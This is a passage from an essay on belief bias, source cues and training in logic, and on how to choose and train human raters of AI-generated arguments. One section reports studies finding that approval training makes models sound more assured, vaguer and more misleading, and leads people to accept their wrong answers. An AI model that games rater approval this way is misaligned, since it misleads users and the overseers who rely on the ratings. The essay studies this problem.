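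Those concerns are reasonable when the speaker thinks the borrowed premise is false. Someone who does not value loyalty can honestly say, "You think loyalty matters most, and loyalty supports this policy." If they say, "Loyalty matters most, so support this policy," they assert a premise they reject, and the argument is unsound by their own standards. The claim about diseased Americans in the health care experiment raises a further problem, because presenting sick people as a source of contamination might win support for insuring them while making people more willing to shun them. Feinberg and Willer acknowledge that reframing could reinforce values the speaker opposes, and that political movements have used it to justify atrocities.

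A premise the audience likes may also get less scrutiny than it should, much as an argument with a believable conclusion does. None of the reframing experiments varied whether the argument was sound, so they cannot show whether people are worse at spotting a fault in an argument that appeals to their own values. Researchers could test this well with the fairness argument for military spending, by giving some readers a version that compares the military with other ways of reducing poverty and seeing whether liberals prefer it to the original.

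### When a story becomes a flaw

Stories can supply facts that bear directly on a moral question. Someone who has never met an asylum seeker may not know what it is like to wait years for a decision, and a truthful account can tell them. A single case can also refute a general principle, as vaccination refutes the principle that causing a child pain is always wrong. The case need not be real, as long as the reader can see what the principle implies.

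But a single case can't show how common something is. Green and Brock's story about the mall could make a reader more wary of psychiatric patients in general, although it describes only one. Even if every detail were true, the reader would need to know how many patients spend time outside hospital without hurting anyone, and a gripping story gives them little reason to ask. The same problem arises when an author uses a true story about one refugee, whether they became a doctor or committed a robbery, to support a policy for all refugees.

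Morally irrelevant details can also persuade people. A photograph of a child may raise more money if the child is pretty, though that doesn't make the child's need any greater. Leaving someone out of a story can have a similar effect. A story about a tenant who loses their home may lead readers to support a ban on evictions, but they might judge the ban differently if the story included the neighbour the tenant had been threatening.

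## When relying on a cue is reasonable

Some cues are evidence of whether a claim is true, unlike a child's looks, which are unrelated to how much help the child needs. A toxicologist is more likely than a passer-by to be right about a pesticide, and a conclusion that contradicts most of what a reader knows is probably false. Some psychologists therefore object to calling belief bias and source effects errors. They think readers who consider their existing beliefs or the argument's author are often using evidence they would be foolish to ignore.

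### Prior belief and reliability as evidence

The most developed version of this objection is the Bayesian account of argument. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, treat belief as a matter of degree and an argument as evidence that ought to change it by a certain amount. Bayes' rule gives that amount. In odds form, it is

P(C | e) / P(¬C | e) = [P(C) / P(¬C)] × [P(e | C) / P(e | ¬C)]

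C is the claim, ¬C is its denial and e is the evidence. The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, which are the reader's odds that the claim is true before seeing the evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. A reader who starts at 50% has odds of 1 to 1. Evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true raises those odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should leave the odds unchanged.

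Hahn and Oaksford developed the account to explain why some supposed fallacies are good arguments. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" has the same form as "This drug is safe, because no trial has found side effects." But trials would probably have found side effects if the drug were dangerous, whereas nobody has a test that would show ghosts don't exist. *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) extends this into a general theory in which an argument's strength depends on its content as well as its form. *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation* (Hahn, 2020) adds that the drug argument is worthless if nobody has run a trial, because there would be no reports of side effects whether or not the drug was safe.

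The same reasoning applies to sources. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, show that a source's reliability is part of the likelihood ratio. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a source is reliable and always reports the truth, and a 40% chance that its reports are no better than a coin toss. If the claim is true, the chance that the source endorses it is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the claim is false, the chance is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The ratio is 4, so a reader who starts at 50% should go to 80%. A reader who can't check the evidence the source describes should go no higher, however impressive that evidence is.

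Hahn and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. In their first experiment, 97 sixth-form students read short conversations and rated how convinced the listener should be. In one conversation, the speaker called a drug safe because either one experiment or fifty had found no side effects. The speaker had read this in either the journal *Science* or a circular email. Ratings rose with both the amount of evidence and the reliability of the source, and were especially high when more evidence came from the more reliable source, as the account predicts. In the second experiment, 120 undergraduates read a strong, weak or very weak case for an energy drink, from either a consumer watchdog or a circular email. The source made a significant difference only to the weak case, which relied on testimonials from athletes.

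Hahn and colleagues regard both results as support for the Bayesian account. But the account allows a good source to increase or reduce the effect of better evidence, depending on how convincing the argument already is, so the second experiment could hardly have contradicted it. The results are better evidence that people consider source and content together than that they give each the right weight.

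Madsen and Wong (2023) tested the two theories in *Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model*. They asked 260 people to read about a woman deciding what to buy or bet on, and to judge how likely she was to follow a man's advice. She was described as either knowledgeable and motivated or neither. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that arguments will matter more to the first kind of person and sources to the second, but participants gave weight to both in each case. On a scale from 0 to 1, their estimates were 0.44 higher for a reliable adviser than for an unreliable one, and 0.13 higher for a strong argument than for a weak one. This is a poor test of the elaboration likelihood model, though, because the study varied the motivation of a character in a story, and participants may have read just as carefully in both conditions.

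### Vigilant rather than gullible

A second defence of relying on cues comes from evolutionary psychology. Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. Speakers often gain by misleading their listeners, so communication would not have remained worthwhile if listeners had believed everything. Sperber and colleagues compare this vigilance to walking through a crowd, where people trust strangers not to bump into them but still watch for the one who isn't looking.

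People can be vigilant towards the source of a message, by considering whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, or towards its content, by checking whether it fits what they already believe. When it doesn't fit, they have to doubt either the speaker or their own beliefs. Belief bias looks much like this check on content.

Some evidence suggests that people believe what they are told by default. In experiments by Gilbert and colleagues, people read statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then learned whether each was true or false. People who were distracted while learning this tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the effect disappeared.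 The objection is fair, but people's vigilance is only as reliable as the signs they use. Sperber and colleagues note that people are bad at detecting lies from behaviour, and that they judge a face's trustworthiness much the same after a tenth of a second as with unlimited time.

Mercier and Sperber argue in *Why do humans reason?* that the function of reasoning is to produce and evaluate arguments. People look mainly for reasons that support their own side. This seems a defect in someone thinking alone, but it is efficient when people who disagree want to find the right answer, because each side makes its own case and checks the other's. It fails when everyone agrees, because nobody then has a reason to check.

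People do change their minds when they meet good evidence. In *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, Bardolph and Coulson (2017) had 124 students read six arguments on each of three issues, including the death penalty and animal testing. The arguments were all in favour on one issue, all against on another, and mixed on the third. Students gave higher ratings to arguments they agreed with, but their opinions still moved towards the side they had read, whatever they had thought before. After mixed arguments, their opinions did not move on average. *Assessing Civic Competence Against The Normative Benchmark Of Considered Opinions* (Kim, 2017) reports three experiments on political topics in which people also took account of how certain the evidence was, including when it counted against their views.

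In the interview *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, Mercier says that dozens or perhaps hundreds of experiments show people moving in the expected direction when they get good arguments, though "maybe not enough". There is better evidence that people move in the right direction than that they move by the right amount. In an older type of experiment, people watched an experimenter draw coloured chips from a bag and estimated which mixture of colours it held. They usually changed their estimates less than Bayes' rule requires. Hahn and colleagues suggest that participants may not have trusted the experimenter. Such distrust would have been justified, because the supposedly random draws were typically arranged in advance.

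### Questions that a cue cannot answer

The Bayesian defence applies to judging whether a claim is true. It doesn't extend to judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises, because the reader's opinion of the conclusion is no help there. Hahn and colleagues accept that in some contexts an argument should "stand on its own". The students who judged the cigarette syllogisms were in such a context, because their instructions were to assume the premises and say what followed. An evaluator who has to find the faults in an argument is in a similar position. The evaluator may reasonably still believe that contract killers deserve prison, but that belief is no reason to accept a bad argument for it.

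People who reason in line with Bayes' rule can still have false beliefs. Hahn points out that neither logic nor probability theory can establish whether an argument's premises are true. Someone who starts out almost certain of a false moral principle can discount every good argument against it without breaking any rule of probability. New observations may eventually correct a similar mistake about a factual question, but there may be nothing comparable to correct a moral one.

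A reader can also count the same cue twice. Suppose an argument for banning a pesticide has a likelihood ratio of 2. Before reading it, one reader thinks a ban is 80% likely to be right, and another thinks it is 20% likely. Bayes' rule already accounts for these starting points, so both readers should multiply their odds by 2. But the first reader, who likes the conclusion, finds the argument unusually strong and multiplies by 4. The second, who dislikes the conclusion, finds the argument worthless and multiplies by 1.

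| | Before | After, counting prior belief once | After, counting it twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader who favours the ban | 80% | 89% | 94% |
| Reader who opposes the ban | 20% | 33% | 20% |

The two readers start 60 points apart. They end up 56 points apart if they count the argument once, and 74 points apart if they count it twice.

It is sometimes reasonable to rate an argument lower because its conclusion seems false. If the argument rests on the author's word, an implausible conclusion is a reason to trust the author less. This doesn't apply when readers can see all the reasons for themselves. Bardolph and Coulson's results suggest that people count their beliefs twice to some extent, since students gave higher ratings to arguments they agreed with and moved further towards arguments they rated highly. But the effect was not strong enough to make the two sides' views diverge.

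Readers similarly count an author's credentials twice if they treat them as evidence for the argument's logic as well as its facts, as people seem to have done with the Harvard psychologist's syllogisms.

### Cue validity

How far a reader should rely on a cue depends on its cue validity, or how well it separates good arguments from bad ones in a given setting. Suppose that half the arguments someone reads are sound, and that 80% of the sound ones and 40% of the unsound ones have an assured tone. The likelihood ratio is 80/40 = 2, so an assured tone should raise the reader's estimate of the probability that an argument is sound from 50% to 67%. Out of 100 arguments, 60 would have an assured tone, and 40 of those would be sound. The other 20% of the sound arguments and 60% of the unsound ones have a hesitant tone, which should lower the reader's estimate to 25%.

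Now suppose that somebody rewrites every argument, changing only its tone, until 95% of the sound ones and 95% of the unsound ones seem assured. The ratio is then 95/95 = 1, so an assured tone should leave the reader 50% sure that an argument is sound. A reader who still follows the old rule will be 67% sure.

| | Sound arguments that sound assured | Unsound arguments that sound assured | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an assured argument is sound |
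|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before polishing | 80% | 40% | 2 | 67% |
| After polishing | 95% | 95% | 1 | 50% |

A reader who accepted every assured argument and rejected all the others would at first have the same hit and false-alarm rates as Reader A in the opening section, and so a d′ of 1.09. After the polishing, the reader would accept 95% of both sound and unsound arguments, so d′ would be zero. Because they would still be using the same method, they might not notice from their own reading that it had stopped working.

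With regular feedback, the reader would find out. Without it, as in the weight-guessing experiments of Sah and colleagues, confident advisers keep their influence whether or not they deserve it. Another way to learn is to notice how often a source agrees with one's own judgment. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, had 46 people judge which of two boxes contained more dots, with advice from four virtual advisers. One group received feedback on the right answers and the other did not. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Participants got about 71% of the judgments right on their own, so they would have agreed with the better advisers on about 62% of trials and with the worse ones on about 54%. On average, people rated the better advisers as more competent, and feedback did not significantly change this. In the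 group without feedback, however, the difference fell just short of significance.

This method works only if the adviser and the person make their mistakes independently. An adviser who made the same mistakes as the participants would always agree with them and seem infallible, while being right on 71% of trials. In later experiments, Pescetelli and Yeung made the advice depend on what people had already answered, which distorted the ratings in the way we would expect. Agreement is therefore a poor sign of soundness when a reader and an author share moral blind spots.

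### What approval training does to cues

This kind of polishing can happen without anyone intending it. Many AI developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or approval training, which *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes in three steps. People first rate a model's answers or choose between them. Developers then use these ratings to build a second model, the reward model, which predicts how people would rate other answers. Finally, they adjust the original model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

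Suppose that raters comparing moral arguments often can't tell which ones have a false premise. If assured arguments are sound more often, it is sensible to prefer them, and the reward model will learn to score assurance highly. But it is much easier to give an argument an assured tone than to make an unsound argument sound, so training a model to score highly will tend to make nearly all its arguments assured while improving their soundness much less. The raters may have made no mistake in reasoning, because the cue worked for the arguments they saw, but training on their choices produced arguments for which it no longer works.

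Training also makes agreement less informative. Arguments with flaws that raters notice get low scores and become rarer, so the remaining flaws will increasingly be ones that raters miss, and raters' approval will overstate how good the arguments are.

There is reasonable evidence that approval training changes style. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests that style is the best way to understand what the method does. In its example, a strong model that had not yet had this training completed a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush but rambled about the governor of Florida and an executive order. A model with the training would give the name in one clear sentence. Here the style helps the reader, and the fact is correct either way.

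The evidence that raters reward assurance for its own sake is weaker. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often choose a confident answer that is slightly wrong over an accurate, hedged one, so training favours confident assertion. But it is a conceptual paper and relies on a 2020 study for this claim.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after approval training. The share of answers that got the top rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%, but misleading language also became more common. On a set of political questions, empty rhetoric increased by about 6%, unverified claims by 4%, and paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, also by 4%. Weasel words, which are vague qualifiers that avoid commitment, increased most, by about 10%. Approval training can therefore make models' language vaguer as well as more assertive, so a careful-sounding qualifier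 can lose its cue validity just as an assured tone can. The paper measured the language and the ratings, not how often people accepted false answers.

In an early experiment, Wen and colleagues found that approval training made people more likely to accept a model's wrong answers (cited in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, 2026).

Not all rater mistakes have this effect. *RLTHF* (2025) reports that two widely used sets of human preferences contain many wrong choices. The researchers reversed the choices that a reward model disagreed with, which were 25% of one set and 20% of the other, and a model trained on the reversed choices improved more. These percentages depend on the reward model's judgment, so they are not an independent count of human errors. Random slips by tired raters would mostly cancel out, though they would make training less efficient. But if most raters share a preference,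 such as a liking for a confident tone, the reward model will learn it along with whatever they got right.

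## Who notices weak arguments

If most raters miss the same flaw, approval training will reward arguments that contain it, so developers have a reason to look for raters who notice more flaws than most people. Psychologists have found several traits that predict who gives weak arguments low ratings. But some people give every argument a low rating, so low ratings for weak arguments don't by themselves show good judgment.

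### Sensitivity and scepticism

Sensitivity to argument quality is the difference between the ratings a person gives to strong arguments and the ratings the same person gives to weak ones. General scepticism is a tendency to rate all arguments low. Suppose three people rate the same arguments from 1 to 5:

| | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
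| Ben | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Cora | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Anna and Ben are equally sensitive, but Ben is more sceptical. Cora barely distinguishes strong arguments from weak ones, yet would look like the best judge in an experiment that used only weak arguments. Sensitivity and scepticism correspond roughly to d′ and c, though the gap between two average ratings also depends on how much of the scale a person uses.

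### Four traits and how to measure them

Cognitive ability is how well someone can reason when they try. Hutmacher, Appel and colleagues (2024), in *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change*, measured one part of it with short logic problems. In one problem, the pedal is depressed if the oil drips or the engine whirrs, and the oil is dripping. People had to pick the conclusion that follows (the pedal is depressed) from five options.

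Cognitive reflection is the tendency to check an answer that comes to mind easily. In the best-known puzzle used to measure it, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when the right answer is 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

Researchers measure need for cognition, the enjoyment of thinking, by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I prefer complex to simple problems."

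Actively open-minded thinking is the willingness to consider other opinions, look for evidence against one's own and put off a decision until there is enough evidence. In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023) recommend a questionnaire of 13 statements, which people rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 6 (agree strongly). Agreeing with "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness" lowers the score.

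Tests of ability and reflection have right answers, while the two questionnaires rely on people's descriptions of themselves. Stanovich and Toplak point out that intelligence tests don't show whether people will use a skill when nothing prompts them to. Someone who can define a control group in an exam may not think to check whether there was one when reading about a new medicine.

### The Argument Evaluation Test

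Stanovich and West designed the Argument Evaluation Test in 1997 to separate a person's sensitivity to argument quality from their opinions. In each item, a character called Dale states a belief and gives a reason for it, a critic objects, and Dale replies. People rate only the reply, from 1 (very weak) to 4 (very strong).

*How to test rationality?*, a discussion on an online philosophy forum, reproduces one of the items. Dale thinks the government should keep developing a fuel-efficient jet engine because the engine could save $1.5 billion over ten years. The critic points out that finishing the project will cost more than $2 billion. Dale replies that the government has already invested $4 billion and that it would be foolish to waste it. This is the sunk cost fallacy, since the $4 billion is gone whether or not the project continues. Eight experts gave the reply a median rating of 1.5,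 and participants gave it an average of 1.93.

Participants also say how far they agree with each of Dale's beliefs. The researchers can then fit an equation to each person's ratings:

rating = a + b₁ × (experts' median rating) + b₂ × (person's agreement with Dale's belief)

The weight b₁ measures how strongly a person's ratings depend on the quality of the replies when their own opinion is held constant, and b₂ measures how strongly the ratings depend on their opinion when quality is held constant. The constant a reflects the person's general scepticism. If Ben rates every reply one point lower than Anna, his a is one point lower and his b₁ and b₂ are the same as hers.

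On average, people's judgments of the replies depended more on their own opinions than on the replies' quality. Quality mattered more to the judgments of people with higher cognitive ability and of those who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking. Stanovich and Toplak report that the link with open-minded thinking was moderate and remained when they controlled for cognitive ability.

The test's answer key is based on the opinions of eight experts, and some forum members object to that. One argues that Dale's reply about the engine deserves a 1 because it ignores the critic's point. The reply's median rating was 1.5, so four of the eight experts gave it a 2 or more. Some items have a median of 2.5, which means half the experts thought the reply was weak and half thought it was strong. Such disagreement makes the test less precise, but it does not favour any particular participant unless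 the experts share a bias. Shared bias is a bigger worry for moral items. In the item on capital punishment, Dale replies that murderers get what they deserve, and an expert's rating of that reply may depend on their own view of punishment.

### Intelligence and myside bias

Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence and arguments in a way that favours one's own opinions. Later experiments by Stanovich and West mostly found that more intelligent people were as prone to it as others.

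In one experiment, researchers told American students that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. Other students read that an American car, the Ford Explorer, was equally dangerous and that Germany was considering a ban, and 51% thought Germany should ban it. Students with above-average intelligence scores were just as biased as the rest. The same was true when students rated arguments about abortion that experts had judged to be about equally good. The researchers also looked at 15 issues on which students' opinions matched their own circumstances or politics (smokers, for example, were less likely to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful). The more intelligent students were no less biased on any of these issues. Students vary less in ability than the general population,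 which makes a link between intelligence and bias harder to find, but several of the correlations were almost exactly zero.

More intelligent people show less belief bias with syllogisms. Stanovich's group attributes this to the instructions, which tell people to assume the premises and ignore what they know. Intelligence helps people set their opinions aside when told to, but it doesn't seem to make them do so unprompted. If this is right, telling evaluators to ignore their own view of the conclusion should help the more intelligent ones most.

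Open-minded thinking doesn't reduce myside bias either. Stanovich and Toplak call this a paradox, because being open-minded almost means avoiding that bias. In one study, liberals and conservatives who scored high on open-minded thinking disagreed more about climate change than those who scored low, though other researchers did not find this. Open-minded thinking may fail to reduce the bias partly because researchers measure it as the difference between people's ratings of their own side's arguments and the other side's, so someone who becomes stricter with both sides by the same amount gets the same bias score.

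### Fallacies on five controversial topics

Open-minded thinking had roughly this effect in *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, a 2024 study of 1,325 Finns. They rated 50 fallacious arguments about cannabis, euthanasia, genetically modified food, immigration and nuclear power, from 1 (very poorly justified) to 5 (very well justified). One argument was that countries should not use more nuclear power because splitting atoms by force is unnatural. On average, they gave 2.63 to fallacies that supported their own view and 1.98 to fallacies that opposed it.

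The researchers measured several traits, including scientific reasoning. For example, they told participants that American states with larger parks have fewer endangered species, and asked whether this shows that bigger parks would save endangered species, which it doesn't. Each figure in the table is the change in ratings, in standard deviations, that goes with scoring one standard deviation higher on a trait when the other traits stay the same. A negative figure means stricter ratings.

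| Trait | Fallacies supporting the reader's view | Fallacies opposing it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific reasoning | −0.26 | −0.08 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| Cognitive reflection | −0.13 | +0.04 |
| Need for cognition | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Trust in intuition | +0.16 | +0.07 |

Scientific reasoning and reflection helped readers notice fallacies mainly in arguments for their own side. People who enjoyed thinking, a trait called need for cognition, were slightly stricter with the other side's fallacies but no stricter with their own side's, so they were slightly more biased.

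Together, the traits accounted for about 21% of the variation in people's overall ratings of fallacies. On individual topics, attitudes accounted for 21.0% of the variation on average, and traits for a further 7.4%. This comparison somewhat favours attitudes, because the researchers entered them into the analysis first, which credited them with any variation they shared with traits.

The study cannot show whether these traits make people better at telling weak arguments from strong ones or only more sceptical of all arguments. Participants also rated 20 strong arguments, but the researchers used these as fillers and did not analyse them, so someone who rated every argument as weak would have scored very well.

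Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, separately measured how well people tell true claims from false ones (d′) and their cut-off for accepting a claim, though with news headlines instead of arguments. In their first study, 274 Americans judged whether 80 political headlines were true. Cognitive reflection correlated .30 with d′ and .02 with the cut-off, while open-minded thinking correlated .28 with d′ and .15 with the cut-off, so both traits were linked mainly to better discrimination. Both correlations with d′ replicated in a second study, in which 222 people judged statements about COVID-19 vaccines. Neither trait was reliably linked to less myside bias.

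### Choosing between two syllogisms

Another way to keep scepticism out of the results is to make people choose between two arguments. Trippas, Verde and Handley (2014), in *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, showed people two syllogisms and asked which was valid.

In the first two experiments, people could see both syllogisms at once, and the believability of the conclusions had no detectable effect. In the third, people could see only one set of premises at a time, and they were more accurate when the conclusions were unbelievable. Two more experiments confirmed this and found that the effect depended on people's cognitive ability and how analytically they tend to think. This fits the earlier finding that reflective people judged syllogisms better when the conclusions were unbelievable, while believability made little difference for other people.

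In these experiments, reflective people seem to have their largest advantage when they doubt the conclusion, whereas in the Finnish study their advantage was largest for fallacies they agreed with. This is probably because the materials differed. All the scored arguments in the Finnish study were fallacies, so people could correctly reject those from the other side just by disliking them. But half of the syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions are valid, and recognising those takes reasoning.

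The first two experiments also suggest that showing evaluators two competing arguments side by side is an easy precaution against the effect of belief. Whether this removes the effect for longer moral arguments is unknown.

### Repetition and corrections

The traits that predict who spots bad arguments don't seem to protect people from the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe statements more when they are repeated. De keersmaecker et al. (2019) ran seven studies of the effect with 2,196 people in total. Six used trivia such as "Othello was the last opera of Verdi", and the seventh used political headlines. Repetition increased belief in every study. In the first, students judged 64% of repeated statements true, compared with 42% of new ones.

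The researchers then tested whether the effect was smaller in people with higher cognitive ability or a more analytic style of thinking, and found no consistent link. The combined data were about 21 times as likely if cognitive ability was unrelated to the effect as if it was related, and about 8 times as likely for cognitive reflection. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of the studies estimated each person's susceptibility from only ten repeated and ten new statements. Calio and colleagues showed that such estimates are too unreliable to rank people well, though a strong protective effect would probably still have shown up.

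Intelligence did help a little when people had to give up something false. Hutmacher and colleagues had people read an invented article about an Estonian company that let employees choose their own hours. In one version, the policy had lost the company money. A fact-checker's correction then said that the losses came from expired supply contracts. People who did better on logic problems changed their attitudes more after the correction. Each additional standard deviation in ability went with 0.15 standard deviations more attitude change in the first experiment (355 people) and 0.17 in the second (725 people). Accounting for this effect explained only about 1% more of the variation in how much people's attitudes changed.

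Need for cognition had no significant effect of its own in either experiment, even with a much longer questionnaire in the second. Its link with argument quality also shrank in the replications of the 1983 study, so there is little reason to select evaluators who score high on it.

### What to screen evaluators for

The best-supported traits to test applicants for are cognitive reflection, scientific reasoning and open-minded thinking. Applicants can't raise their scores on the first two by guessing which attitude the employer wants, but the bat-and-ball puzzle, a cognitive reflection question, is now so well known that it needs replacing.

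Open-minded thinking is harder to measure fairly. Older questionnaires include statements such as "Beliefs should always be revised in response to new information or evidence." Stanovich and Toplak suggest that religious people may take "beliefs" to mean their faith, while secular people think of something they would easily give up. In one study, replacing "belief" with "opinion" weakened the correlation between the questionnaire and religious belief from −.42 to −.20. A developer who screened applicants with the old wording would turn away many religious people for a poor reason, and might lose those most likely to question a secular moral premise.

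Screening applicants for cognitive reflection would probably improve accuracy only slightly. In the study of political headlines, the average d′ was 0.52, and it was about 0.15 higher for each additional standard deviation of cognitive reflection. Keeping the more reflective half of applicants would therefore raise the average d′ to about 0.64, and keeping only the top tenth would raise it to about 0.78. With a neutral cut-off and equal numbers of true and false headlines, accuracy would rise from 60% to 63% with the first screen and to 65% with the second. The gain may be larger for logic. In the syllogism study that compared reflective people with the rest, the d′ values correspond to 68% correct for reflective people and 61% for the rest when the conclusion was believable, and to 75% and 60% when it was not.

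Whether evaluators notice weak arguments may depend more on their opinions than on their traits. In the Finnish study, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the combined measure of thinking style and scientific reasoning rated fallacies on their own side roughly 0.2 points lower. People rated fallacies on the opposing side 0.65 points lower than those on their own side. A panel that includes people who reject a conclusion may therefore catch more bad arguments for it than a more reflective panel that accepts it, though it will probably reject more good ones too.

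Developers could also test the skill directly by giving applicants strong and weak arguments and measuring how well they tell them apart. Muenchow, Richter and colleagues point out that the Argument Evaluation Test specifically measures belief bias, and that they knew of no established test for arguments within longer scientific texts. A test for moral arguments would be harder to write, because its weak arguments would need faults that nearly everyone accepts as faults. An applicant could pass it and still miss any false moral premise that its writers also believed.

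## Whether training in logic and critical thinking helps

Developers who can't find enough good judges could try to train them. A course might teach evaluators to recognise when a conclusion follows from its premises, or to spot faults in everyday arguments, such as a sample that is too small. It might also help them avoid being swayed by cues, such as a conclusion they already believe. Someone can have one of these skills and lack the others. Intelligent people, for example, seem less prone to belief bias than others only when told to ignore what they know. So evidence that a course improves one skill is weak evidence that it improves the others.

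### Courses in formal logic

Cheng, Holyoak, Nisbett and Oliver (1986) found that 40 hours of teaching on "if… then" statements, including the usual mistakes, did not significantly improve participants' performance on four Wason selection tasks, according to Attridge and Inglis (2013) in *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*. In the standard version of the task, people see four cards marked A, D, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people have to say which cards they would need to turn over to check the rule "If there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other." The answer is A and 7, because a 7 with an A on its back would break the rule. Only about 10% of people got this right in 1968.

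The task is a questionable test of a logic course because it doesn't require anyone to judge whether a conclusion follows from premises. Some researchers question whether it measures reasoning with "if" at all. *Does studying logic improve logical reasoning?* (Attridge, Aberdein and Inglis, 2016) used a more sophisticated measure with students taking a course in formal logic. Only the students who had studied logic before improved significantly. The researchers conclude that people can learn to think logically with enough exposure. But students who choose to study more logic may also be the ones who learn it most easily.

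Other logic courses seem to have had some effect outside the classroom. *Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Graphical and Sentential Logic Teaching* (Stenning, 1995) found that undergraduate courses improved performance on a range of verbal reasoning problems, though which teaching method suited students depended on their aptitudes. Quintana and Schunn (2019) studied almost 15,000 undergraduates and found that an introductory logic course raised grades, especially for low achievers (by 0.18 standard deviations), but grades are weak evidence of whether those students became better judges of arguments.

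### One fallacy, taught directly

The clearest evidence that short training can improve judgments of validity comes from *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* (2025) by Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens. They taught Australian students to recognise arguments such as "If the tumour disappears, then the cancer is cured. The cancer is cured. So the tumour disappeared." The conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises allow the cancer to be cured without the tumour disappearing. The argument about the contract killer makes the same mistake.

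The students judged arguments before and after training, which consisted of slides with diagrams and a 12-question test with feedback. In the first experiment, 202 students took the test once and averaged 67%. In the second, 130 students studied fewer kinds of argument, and anyone who scored below 90% had to repeat the training, up to three rounds in all. About three-quarters reached 90%.

For each form of argument, the researchers compared how often students accepted a conclusion that matched the wording of the premises and how often they accepted one that clashed with it. A perfect reasoner would accept every matching conclusion when the form is valid, which gives a gap of 100 percentage points. For the fallacies, neither conclusion follows, so the gap should be zero. These are the estimated gaps when students judged validity:

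| | Valid forms, before | Valid forms, after | Fallacies, before | Fallacies, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 81 | 78 | 81 | 50 |
| Experiment 2 | 97 | 99 | 93 | 21 |

Before the training, students treated the fallacies almost exactly like valid arguments. Afterwards they rejected many more fallacies but still accepted the valid arguments, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more skeptical of arguments in general.

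On other trials, the students had to ignore logic and say whether the conclusion was believable, given what they knew about the world. The fallacies still made conclusions seem more believable, and training made no reliable difference. The gap went from 46 to 37 points in the first experiment, a change that could easily be due to chance, and did not shrink in the second. Ghasemi and colleagues think that people judging believability mostly respond to whether the words of the conclusion match those of the premises.

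Training may therefore help only when evaluators are asked about an argument's logic. An evaluator who has learned about this fallacy will probably catch it if asked whether the conclusion follows, but may not apply the lesson if asked how convincing the argument is. The experiment didn't ask how convincing the arguments were, but that judgment seems closer to judging believability than to judging validity.

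### Belief bias after training

Training can improve people's logic without reducing their belief bias. In the second of these experiments, the students became much better at judging validity, but the training had no reliable effect on their tendency to accept believable conclusions more readily than unbelievable ones. That tendency seems to have shrunk a little in the first experiment. Ghasemi and colleagues also describe an older study by Evans and others, in which simply telling people to consider whether a conclusion must be true did not reduce their biases. A longer explanation reduced belief bias but did not eliminate it.

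Years of study may do more. In *The development of reasoning skills during compulsory 16 to 18 mathematics education*, Attridge, Doritou and Inglis followed 188 pupils at a school in Cyprus, where everyone studies mathematics until 18 but can choose how much. The intensive course took about five hours a week in the first year and included a lot of formal proof in geometry. The other course took a little over two hours. Pupils on the intensive course got better at judging "if… then" arguments and showed less belief bias with syllogisms. The others did not change on either test.

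But the pupils chose their own course, and those who chose the intensive one already did better on tests of intelligence and cognitive reflection. Comparing each group with its own earlier scores partly corrects for this, but abler or keener pupils might also have improved faster without the extra geometry. Inglis and Simpson (2009) faced the same problem with university students. Mathematics students in England reasoned better than arts students when they arrived, and intelligence did not seem to explain the difference. Either their earlier schooling had helped them, or people with a certain style of thinking choose mathematics.

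Some of what looks like belief bias may come from misunderstanding the task, which is easier to fix. Caravona, Macchi and colleagues, in *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias*, note that attempts to reduce the bias have often failed, and that the successful ones did not replicate. They reworded the instructions instead of teaching logic and report a strong improvement in accuracy, even among people with no training. That fits the older suggestion that many people don't realise they should reject a conclusion that merely could be true. A developer could try this before paying for a course, although it hasn't been tested much either.

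All these experiments used conclusions that few people feel strongly about. With political syllogisms, even paying people for correct answers did not reduce the bias, so training that works on problems about tumours or hunger may help less with arguments about abortion.

### Critical-thinking courses

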